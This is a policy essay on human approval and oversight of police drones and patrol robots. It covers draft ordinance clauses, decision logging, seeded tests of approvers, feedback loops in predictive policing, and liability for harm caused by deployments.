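> **Clause 2: Power to stop.** The robot may choose its route, avoid obstacles, keep a chosen subject in view and return to base without approval, if an operator can see what it is doing and stop or redirect it at once. It must avoid areas marked as sensitive and may not record on the way to its destination.

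Testers can check how well software does these things, and approving every turn would distract the operator from the scene. The likely abuse is to pick a destination at the far end of a street the police want to watch and describe the filming as part of the journey. The ban on recording removes most of the benefit, though an operator could still watch live.

> Clause 3: Standing authorizations. The council may allow launches without individual approval for a named type of call if the agency has measured the delay that approval causes and shown that the delay endangers life. The authorization must list the facts that trigger a launch, prohibit any scoring by software, and expire after a year. Someone on duty must be able to stop each flight.

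Defibrillator flights would probably qualify, but Motorola Solutions' automatic launches on high-priority 911 calls would not, because "high priority" covers too many kinds of incident. An agency could stretch even a narrow authorization by coding more calls as the approved type. To discourage this, the council could set a maximum number of flights, after which the authorization lapses until the agency explains the increase.

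> Clause 4: Information and authority. The approver must see the source of the recommendation, how often similar recommendations have been wrong, any sensitive sites or events nearby, and what else could respond. Refusing must be as quick as approving and take effect at once. The approver must record a reason for either answer. The agency may not penalise an approver for refusing in good faith.

Approvers need protection because an employer can give them a power and still punish them for using it. Crootof and colleagues describe doctors who must consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score insists that the score doesn't replace doctors' judgment, but doctors who overrule it risk prosecution. A police agency could similarly penalise pilots for overruling the algorithm, without disciplining anyone, by ranking them on how many calls they reach first. "Penalise"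 should therefore cover bonuses, promotions and shift assignments. The required facts must also appear on the screen where the approver decides, because an agency could otherwise put them behind a tab.

> Clause 5: Workload. Nobody may handle more than one matter at a time that needs judgment. An emergency call, an unanswered recommendation, a robot filming people and a robot following someone each count as one matter. A maximum number of moving robots per person must also be set through testing.

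Without this limit, one pilot could approve everything without proper consideration. Agencies might evade it by listing a second pilot who is unavailable, or by listing the same person on two rosters. Each robot should have a single named operator at all times, and every handover should be logged.

> Clause 6: Emergencies. If someone faces an immediate threat to life, a supervisor may approve a deployment without the usual information or above the workload limit. The supervisor must record the threat at the time, and the exception ends when the threat ends.

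Officers would probably break a rule with no emergency exception in the first serious emergency, and having broken it once for a good reason, they would find it easier to break again. But police can describe almost any 911 call as an emergency, so the exception applies only to one identified threat, not to a whole evening, and a person still has to decide where to send the robot. New Year's Eve, for example, is busy but predictable, so the agency should staff for it instead of relying on the exception.

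> Clause 7: Lost connection. If the operator can't see through the robot's camera or command it for 15 seconds, the robot must stop recording and following. A drone must return to base or land at a site chosen in advance, and a ground robot must stop out of people's way. A drone delivering medical equipment may finish the delivery.

An operator can't stop a robot if the command doesn't reach it. The robot therefore needs what engineers call a safe failure mode, and Crootof and colleagues give "return home" and "stop movement" as examples. A drone also needs an alternative landing site because its dock can fail. According to Police1, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said that about one flight in 1,000 now ends with the drone unable to land in its dock. At that rate, a programme of Brookhaven's size would have about two such flights a year.

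The draft rule depends on what the operator can see and command. Otherwise, an agency might claim that a link carrying only flight data was a working connection, even while the software kept tracking someone no human could see. Federal flight safety rules would override the draft rule if the two conflicted.

> Clause 8: Settings. Only a named official may change alert thresholds, call filters, sensitive areas or automatic functions. Changes that affect whom the robots watch need the council's approval first. A vendor's update must not switch on a new function.

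Settings determine part of the decision before the approver sees anything, and they can change without much notice. EFF reports that Flock was quietly able to turn its drones into flying licence-plate readers in 2025, and that doing this takes very little extra software. An agency might present a change as a trial, or split a large one into small steps, so the council should compare each request with the settings it last approved. The ban on vendors' changes should have one exception, which lets a vendor switch off a function if an agency uses the robot unlawfully. The Policing Project wants vendors to be able to disable robots used this way.

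### The draft applied to the two cases

In case A, the detector locates a bang beside a street festival at 9.40 on a Saturday evening. The screen shows no caller, a fireworks permit and a patrol car two streets away. The approver refuses, taps "known event", and the patrol car goes to look. Five minutes later a caller reports a man bleeding. The call justifies a new recommendation, and the approver launches the robot for 20 minutes. If the video shows someone running away, the operator may ask to follow, and the software can keep the runner in view for ten minutes before someone has to decide again.

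On present evidence, police could not launch a robot automatically after every confirmed gunshot under this draft. In Omaha, launching automatically would save at most 20 seconds, and nobody has shown that a camera arriving that much sooner saves lives.

In case B, the council first has to approve which crimes the forecast counts and how many areas it shows, because these settings affect whom the robot watches. The commander then accepts, changes or rejects the area, giving written reasons and an end time.

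Under the workload limit, a robot that films passers-by for eight hours would occupy one person for eight hours, which removes most of the saving that makes patrol robots attractive. A council could soften the limit by not counting a robot toward it while its camera is off, and the operator could switch the camera on when there is something to see. If police object that the robot is useful only when it films constantly, the council will at least know that it is buying constant filming.

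### One dispatcher at night

The draft is hardest on small agencies. A town with one drone dock might have a single dispatcher from midnight to six, who answers 911 calls and talks to officers by radio. The dispatcher may approve a flight in a quiet moment, but the next emergency call that comes in while the drone is filming breaks the workload limit, so the town could rarely fly at night.

Exempting small agencies would be a mistake, since most American police departments are small and the people they film have the same interests as anyone else. The town could instead have a supervisor in a parked patrol car approve the flight and watch the video, though on a bad night every officer may be driving to the scene. It could also keep the dock closed until morning and respond as it did before it bought the drone.

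Sharing a night desk with neighbouring towns is probably the best solution. Skydio's staffing model uses about 15 pilots to keep three on duty around the clock, or five for each post. A 12-hour night post would therefore need about two and a half people, and if ten towns shared it, each would pay for a quarter of a person. The approver would not know every town, so each town would have to supply a list of its event permits and sensitive sites. When emergencies overlapped, some towns would still have to wait. The towns should also not hire a contractor that charges by the flight, because it would earn nothing when its approver turned a flight down.

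Drone flights that deliver defibrillators deserve an exception. The dispatcher is already talking to the caller about the same patient, and the flight requires little judgment from the dispatcher once the drone is on its way. The council could count the call and the flight as one matter, as long as the drone records nothing.

### Cost and bias

Vendors will object that complying with the draft costs too much. Bry called finding staff the "number one barrier" to starting a drone programme, and said the operators would fill a gymnasium if each of 168 drones had its own. He also said more than 100 agencies can now have one pilot fly several drones, compared with 14 agencies on record in March 2026.

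Making 1,700 approval decisions a year takes less than five hours at ten seconds each, or about 28 hours at a minute each. The expense comes from having someone available at all hours and from watching each scene. But the draft doesn't require a pilot for every drone, since most drones are in their docks at any moment. In Skydio's model, three pilots flying one drone each cover 18 drones, so 168 drones would need 28 pilots on duty, or about 140 on the payroll.

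That is still a lot of money, and some cities won't have it, but they can fly less. EFF notes that many deployments are for low-risk calls, such as loud music, and a city short of pilots could drop those before it cut flights to shootings. If a city can afford to film 28 places at once but not to have anyone watch them, the cost objection is an argument for unsupervised surveillance.

The objection that people may be more biased than the software is stronger, and Green's evidence about judges supports it. If two neighbourhoods each produce ten false gunshot alerts, automatic launches would send ten mistaken flights to each. An approver who refuses eight of the false alerts in the first neighbourhood but only two in the second halves the total, but the first then gets two mistaken flights and the second gets eight. Both are better off than under automatic launches, but the police are treating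 them unequally. The result is worse if the approver also refuses more real alerts in one neighbourhood, because people there lose help they need.

Removing the approver would restore equal treatment only if the city had installed detectors in both places and they were equally accurate. A better first step is to compare approvals and refusals by neighbourhood and narrow the approver's discretion where an unexplained gap appears. For example, the agency could require the same answer everywhere when nobody has called to report the gunfire and the alert coincides with a fireworks permit. If the gap persists, the council has good grounds to replace individual approval of gunshot flights with fixed criteria, even though the draft would otherwise forbid that change.

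Fixed criteria are much harder to write for patrols, where the commander and the forecast may favour the same few streets. The council could instead cap the number of nights a robot spends in any one area each month, whether the proposal came from the commander or the forecast.

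## Checking that the oversight works: logs, tests and responsibility

Even under a careful rule, approvers may approve recommendations without reading them. To find out whether they do, a council needs a record of each decision and a way to test the people who make them.

### What to log for each deployment

The Policing Project proposes that agencies track and disclose, for each deployment, how the robot served an authorized purpose, the nature of the incident, what data and analytics the police used, and how the incident ended, including any enforcement action. These records would give residents a fair idea of what the robot did, but they wouldn't help an auditor judge whether the approver had good grounds for sending it. They would also leave out every case in which the approver refused to send the robot.

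An auditor needs a log entry for every recommendation, whatever the approver decided. The table shows the entry for the gunshot alert at the street festival. The approver refused that recommendation, and five minutes later a caller reported a man bleeding.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Send a drone to 14 Mill Street, 9:40:05 pm |
| Inputs | Readings from three acoustic sensors, the audio clip and a reviewer's confirmation; no 911 call |
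| Software | Version number, alert threshold, and who last changed the settings and when |
| What the approver saw | A saved copy of the screen, with the fireworks permit and the patrol car two streets away |
| Time taken | 8 seconds, with no other matter open |
| Decision and reason | Refused: "known event" |
| Later commands | None; the 9:45 recommendation has its own entry |
| Outcome | Caller reports a wounded man at 9:45; cause of the bang unresolved |

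For an approved flight, the later commands would include each change of route, each approval to follow someone, each handover and the order to return.

Agencies are most likely to leave out the saved screen. Without it, a reviewer would see a refused gunshot alert and a wounded man, and would probably conclude that the approver had made a mistake. The screen shows that the refusal was reasonable at 9:40. The software version matters because an update can make earlier test results obsolete.

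The drone unit shouldn't be able to edit the log. The Policing Project wants outside officials, such as state attorneys general or inspectors general, to audit police robots routinely, and those auditors would need the complete entries. The public version should give the block instead of the house number, since a list of addresses that police drones have visited could embarrass people who did nothing wrong.

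### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that approvers reject or change, doesn't by itself show whether approvers are careful. An agency with good software and careful approvers could reject 2% of 1,000 recommendations, and so could an agency with poor software and approvers who hardly look. Agencies will still be tempted to rely on the rate because it is easy to calculate from the log.

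| | Good software, careful approvers | Poor software, careless approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 20 | 200 |
| Bad ones refused | 18 | 20 |
| Good ones refused | 2 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Bad flights that went ahead | 2 | 180 |
| Expected catches in 30 seeded tests | 27 | 3 |
| Expected bad flights in a random sample of 100 approvals | 0 | 18 |

Demanding a higher override rate wouldn't help, since approvers could meet the target by refusing at random.

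Decision times give only partial evidence of whether pilots review alerts. Nobody can read and weigh four lines in one second, so if a desk's typical decision time is that short, its pilots aren't reviewing the alerts. A typical time of twelve seconds could mean careful reading or distraction. Comparing times across alerts is more useful, since careful approvers take longer over unusual ones. A pilot who spends two seconds on every alert probably isn't reading any of them.

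In a seeded test, the agency mixes deliberately wrong recommendations in with the real ones. Because the agency knows which ones are wrong, it can directly measure how well the approver catches them. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because an approver who catches every address in the middle of a lake may still miss a recommendation that overlooks a fireworks permit.

Reviewing a random sample of real decisions shows how many bad flights were approved. Two reviewers should separately judge each case from the saved screen before they learn what the approver decided or what the drone found. If they often disagree about which flights were bad, the agency has no settled standard to hold approvers to.

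Together, the two methods can also be used to estimate how many bad recommendations the software made. In the second agency, approvers miss 90% of the planted errors, and the sample suggests that about 180 bad flights went ahead, which implies about 200 bad recommendations (180 ÷ 0.9). The estimate fails if the planted errors are much easier or harder to spot than the real ones.

### How many tests are enough

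If approvers catch all 30 seeded tests in a year, the agency may want to announce a miss rate of zero. But approvers who miss one bad recommendation in ten would still catch 30 in a row about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the value of *m* that solves this equation:

(1 − m)³⁰ = 0.05

The true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 5%, the agency needs 59 tests without a miss. If the miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in 59 tests would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. If approvers miss one, the agency needs 93 tests in total.

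For a programme the size of Brookhaven's, with about 1,700 calls a year, 59 tests a year would mean one about every six days. That is manageable, but it measures only the desk as a whole, so the combined result could mask one poor pilot among five. If the five share the tests, each gets about 12, and a pilot who catches all 12 could still have a miss rate of 22%.

Comparing catch rates between neighbourhoods takes even more tests. If approvers catch 80% of bad recommendations in one neighbourhood and 60% in another, an agency would need roughly 80 tests in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Few agencies could run that many, but towns that shared a night desk could pool their results.

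### Testing in live dispatch or in simulation

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Planting test alerts in a working police dispatch room is riskier, because a screener can hold a bag while checking whether the weapon is real, but a shooting victim needs help immediately. A planted alert could distract a pilot from a real one. Worse, a pilot who knows about the tests might dismiss a real but odd alert as another test.

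An agency can reduce these dangers. If the approver accepts a planted alert, the software should block the launch and reveal the test at once, so that no drone leaves its dock and nobody gets filmed. The software should also cancel a test the moment a real call comes in. The agency should delete planted alerts from its crime data, or a forecast could later count a test as a shooting.

If, as a precaution, tests run only when the desk is quiet, the catch rate measures only how approvers perform on quiet shifts, but they are most likely to miss things on busy ones.

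To be fair to staff, the agency should tell them that tests happen, but not when. It should use the first results to fix screens and workloads before it disciplines anyone. Otherwise approvers will learn to protect themselves by refusing any unusual recommendation, even when someone needs help.

Simulation lets an agency test approvers on a night as busy as New Year's Eve without putting anyone at risk. The agency can replay recorded alerts on a console that isn't connected to the drones, and fit 59 planted errors into a few sessions. But people try harder in an exercise, so it makes sense to run most tests in simulation, including all the busy and dangerous scenarios, and a few in live dispatch to check whether approvers do as well in routine work.

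Case B, the patrol forecast, is safer to test live because hours pass between the approval and the patrol. A supervisor could add to the forecast an area that the rules plainly exclude, such as the street outside a mosque during prayers. If the commander approves the area, the supervisor could remove it before the robot leaves. Such tests can show whether the commander applies the exclusions, but not whether they choose well among the permitted areas.

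In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) worked out how such a simulation might measure human control. They considered a robot that searches burning buildings, passes morally sensitive decisions to a human and makes the rest itself. The human has to notice when the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision, and take over that decision. The researchers put six deliberately provocative statements about measurement to five experts in an online discussion of about 90 minutes.

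All five experts thought that misses by an overloaded operator point to a lack of meaningful control. They also warned against judging control from a single result, because chance can make the result better or worse than the quality of control would suggest. Two of them considered the hit rate, the share of decisions wrongly kept by the system that the human takes back, important. They were much less concerned about unnecessary interventions.

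That last view doesn't carry over to police drones, because a victim may wait longer for help when an approver refuses a good recommendation, whereas a firefighter who takes back a decision unnecessarily makes a choice that the robot could have made.

Verhagen and colleagues propose pausing the simulation at random moments to ask operators what is happening, recording their hit rate, and interviewing them afterwards about why they missed things. The results feed into four scores, which measure how much control people exert, how involved the operator is, how well the operator understands and can work with the robot, and whether the operator understands their moral responsibility. Each score limits the ones after it, so an operator who fully understands their moral responsibility but can't work the controls still gets a low final score.

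They advise looking at all the scores, not just the last. In their example, an overloaded operator gets a final score of 0 and an inexperienced one gets 2, yet the overloaded operator may be easier to help because only one thing is wrong. The interviews would be just as useful at a drone desk, where the same missed permit could call for a clearer screen or a second pilot. The method is still a proposal, since the study asked experts how to measure control and did not test any operators.

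The experts also opposed setting a pass mark and preferred to aim for the highest possible score. This is reasonable for designers, but an inspector has to decide whether an agency complies.

### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an inspector can check compliance with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. One is to work through a checklist, asking whether there is a stop button or whether someone has warned the overseers about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an agency can satisfy every item and still have approvers who catch no errors. The other is to test whether overseers detect errors and step in, which takes time and people trained in running experiments.

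The result of even a good experiment may not apply to another agency with different software and staff, and it is unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for example after each update or whenever someone new joins. Some requirements also have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an agency could meet one and fail another.

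Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did its best. An agency should therefore write down its tests and pass marks before it sees the results. For example, it could require approvers to catch at least 80% of planted errors and refuse no more than 10% of good recommendations, because test results can show whether they missed either target.

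As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and moving to testing where the answers aren't clear enough. For police robots, an inspector could settle some points just by looking, such as whether the screen shows event permits and whether refusing takes one tap. Seeded tests would be needed to find out whether approvers notice the permits. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how well the compromise would work.

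### Harm that no single approval reveals

A commander could pass every test and give a sound reason for each night's patrol, and the robot could still spend most of its nights over six months on the same six streets. Each patrol also generates records, which may influence the forecasts used to choose later patrols.

In *To predict and serve?* (*Significance*, 2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on census data and a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times more frequent in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

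Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police, to see where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Once those extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm rated the targeted areas as increasingly risky compared with the rest of the city.

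PredPol did not forecast drug crime, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of the company's actual predictions. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum says the study used drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check, which few other offences have. That is a good reason, but the choice limits the result. Drug records depend unusually heavily on where police look, so the disparity could be much smaller for burglary. The study also assumed the 20% figure rather than measuring it.

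Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that the loop can arise even if officers record crime perfectly accurately wherever they go. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the crime recorded so far.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball, and the officer patrols the matching area. The ball goes back in the urn.
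3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.
4. The area without a patrol adds nothing, whatever happened there.

Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A fair split would give A 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. If red balls stand for A and the urn starts half red, 47.6% of the new balls will be red, which matches the fair split. But once the urn is 47.6% red, the officer visits A less often, and only 45.2% of the new balls are red. The red share keeps falling, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the starting balls and luck.

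Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with the Oakland data. A fair split between the two areas with the most recorded drug crime would have sent 56.7% of patrols to one of them, but the model eventually sent 100% there.

The result is much less extreme when residents' reports also count, because people can report crime in an area without a patrol. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the researchers' formula implies that the first area gets about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%. A city might accept that error. But the formula assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and people who distrust the police may not call them.

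Their remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system drops 90% of the crimes discovered there, but only 10% of those discovered in an area that gets 10% of patrols. In simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right split. The researchers caution that it might not work if reporting is skewed.

### Evidence from real patrols

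Two studies of real police forecasts had more mixed results. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler used a randomized trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas from either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random. The forecasts used burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

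Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, which is a reason to read the study carefully, although its authors are open about its limits. It shows that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, who may have been biased themselves. It covers arrests but not stops or searches. Because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, a slow build-up of skewed records would have affected both, and the comparison would not have revealed it.

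In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added burglary to the forecast, which changed the target areas. The software kept calculating the old areas in the background, so Jabri could compare areas officers had been told to patrol with similar areas they no longer knew about. Patrols reduced serious crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 target areas. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence and in traffic incidents.

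Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, recorded burglary falls and the forecast sends officers elsewhere, but if patrols lead to more traffic stops, recorded offences rise and the forecast sends officers back. A council therefore strongly influences the feedback when it decides which crimes the forecast counts. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, a field experiment in Pittsburgh published in 2020, used offences whose reporting depends less on whether police are present.

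A patrol robot's own detections are an especially poor input to the forecast used to recommend where to send it. If its camera flags a wanted number plate or a person in a closed car park, that record exists only because the robot was there. The simplest safeguard is to mark every incident in the log as reported by a resident or discovered by police, and keep the robot's discoveries out of the forecast. The forecast would lose some information about unreported crimes, but that is better than repeatedly sending the robot to the same places because it has already been there.

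### Reviewing patterns and publishing patrol locations

Somebody has to review all the deployments together. Baum and Laux distinguish between asking whether one decision was acceptable and asking whether the limits on future decisions are adequate. An approver can answer the first question, but answering the second requires someone with the power to change the limits, so the council should see the deployment figures every quarter.

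For each area, those figures should include the hours of filming, the number of recommendations and refusals, and the crimes that residents reported. If one area gets three times as much filming as another with a similar number of reports, the police should explain why. Report counts can also mislead, because people in some areas call the police less often. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) suggests comparing each area's reporting profile with those of areas whose records are otherwise similar. An unusual profile doesn't prove that crime is missing from the records, but the reviewer can use it to decide which areas to ask about.

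One review isn't enough. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulated forecasts in Baltimore, warns that bias in the forecasts could change direction over a longer period.

A quarterly review takes place after the robot has filmed people. If agencies also published patrol locations in advance, as the Policing Project proposes, residents could object before the patrols began, and reporters could compare the locations with a demographic map. According to Isaacs and colleagues, many agencies refuse to reveal even the general locations of their surveillance technology.

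A 400-pound patrol robot is easy to spot and is supposed to deter people by being seen, so police will have a weak argument when they object that criminals can read the list too. Crime might move a few streets away, though. Jabri found no sign of this around the PredPol areas, but those changed every shift and officers had no list to publish, so the finding may not apply to a robot with an announced location. An agency could limit the problem by publishing only the area and the week, not the hours or the exact route.

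The Policing Project's exception for documented "significant reasons" leaves open what counts as significant. A patrol should qualify if publishing its location would reveal where a threatened witness lives, but not merely because offenders might avoid the area, since that reason applies to every patrol and would cancel the rule. The agency ought to write the reason down before the patrol, get approval from someone outside the robot unit, and publish the location once the danger has passed. It should also report how many exceptions it used, because otherwise the council could review a map without knowing that the most controversial patrols were missing.

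Nobody can announce a gunshot response in advance. For case A, the public has to rely on prompt disclosure afterwards.

### Who answers when a deployment goes wrong

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what she calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went off when the system signalled a valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators still received much of the blame for the accident.

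A human-in-the-loop rule puts the approver in this position, since the approver's name is on every flight. But some operators who get the blame are at fault. Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash but not Uber, and the operator could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. A good log helps to show whether an operator was at fault.

| What the log shows after a mistaken flight | Who should mainly answer |
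|---|---|
| The permit was on the screen, and the approver had time to read it | The approver |
| The agency had not loaded that day's permits | The agency |
| The approver was handling three other matters | The agency |
| The detector was wrong far more often than the vendor had stated | The vendor |
| An update had lowered the alert threshold without notice | The vendor, and the agency if its contract allowed this |

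Isaacs and colleagues assign legal liability according to how the harm happened. If a robot works as designed and the police use it for a harmful purpose, the police should pay. The vendor might share the liability if it could have foreseen the misuse and built in a lock against it. If a robot malfunctions during a proper task and, for example, hits a bystander while patrolling, courts could presume that the vendor was at fault and let it use the robot's data to prove otherwise. The police could still be liable for choosing a dangerous place. Their example is the K5 in the Times Square subway station, which has narrow platforms and deep tracks.

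If a robot achieves a proper goal in an unexpected and harmful way, they suggest that both should pay. They also think the operator's liability should increase with the robot's autonomy, because this would discourage police from automating decisions that need judgment. This is the reverse of the usual view about self-driving cars.

This would discourage over-automation only if the liability fell on the agency. An individual pilot doesn't choose how much to automate, so increasing the pilot's liability as the software does more would make the pilot more of a crumple zone. It's also unclear how the scheme would apply when a robot flies perfectly to an address the software got wrong. In that case, responsibility should depend on who could have caught the error, as in the table.

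In the United States, a person harmed by a police robot may struggle to get compensation from anyone. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officers don't have to pay damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Isaacs and colleagues write that, in practice, an earlier court must have ruled on nearly identical facts. In one case, police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling barred police from releasing a dog on someone who is lying down, but it was not similar enough to overcome the officers' immunity.

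Robots will keep creating situations that no court has considered. A ruling about a drone that an officer flew over a garden might not cover drones that software sent there in relays. Many people won't reach the question of whether an earlier ruling applies, because they must first show that the flight violated a right, and filming a public street often doesn't.

Qualified immunity protects individual officials but not cities. Under federal civil rights law, however, a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Suing the city could therefore work for people who challenge a standing authorization or a written patrol plan, which are plainly policies. It is less useful when a single approver broke the rules. Even when officers lose, their employers usually pay, so the threat of damages may do little to make approvers careful.

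Isaacs and colleagues expect some of these lawsuits to target vendors instead, perhaps enough to make parts of the industry unviable for a time. They propose a compensation fund modelled on the one Congress created in the 1980s for people injured by vaccines. Vendors and police agencies would pay into it through a tax on each product, and regulators would set the tax according to the product's safety features and past claims. Victims would claim against the fund, so qualified immunity would not apply.

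Such a fund would work well for someone with a broken arm, but less well for someone who stopped attending a mosque because a robot was outside, since that harm is hard to prove and harder to price. The Policing Project suggests either a right to sue or an independent body with power to redress violations. People who live on an over-patrolled street would benefit more from a body that could order the police to move the robot than from a small payment.
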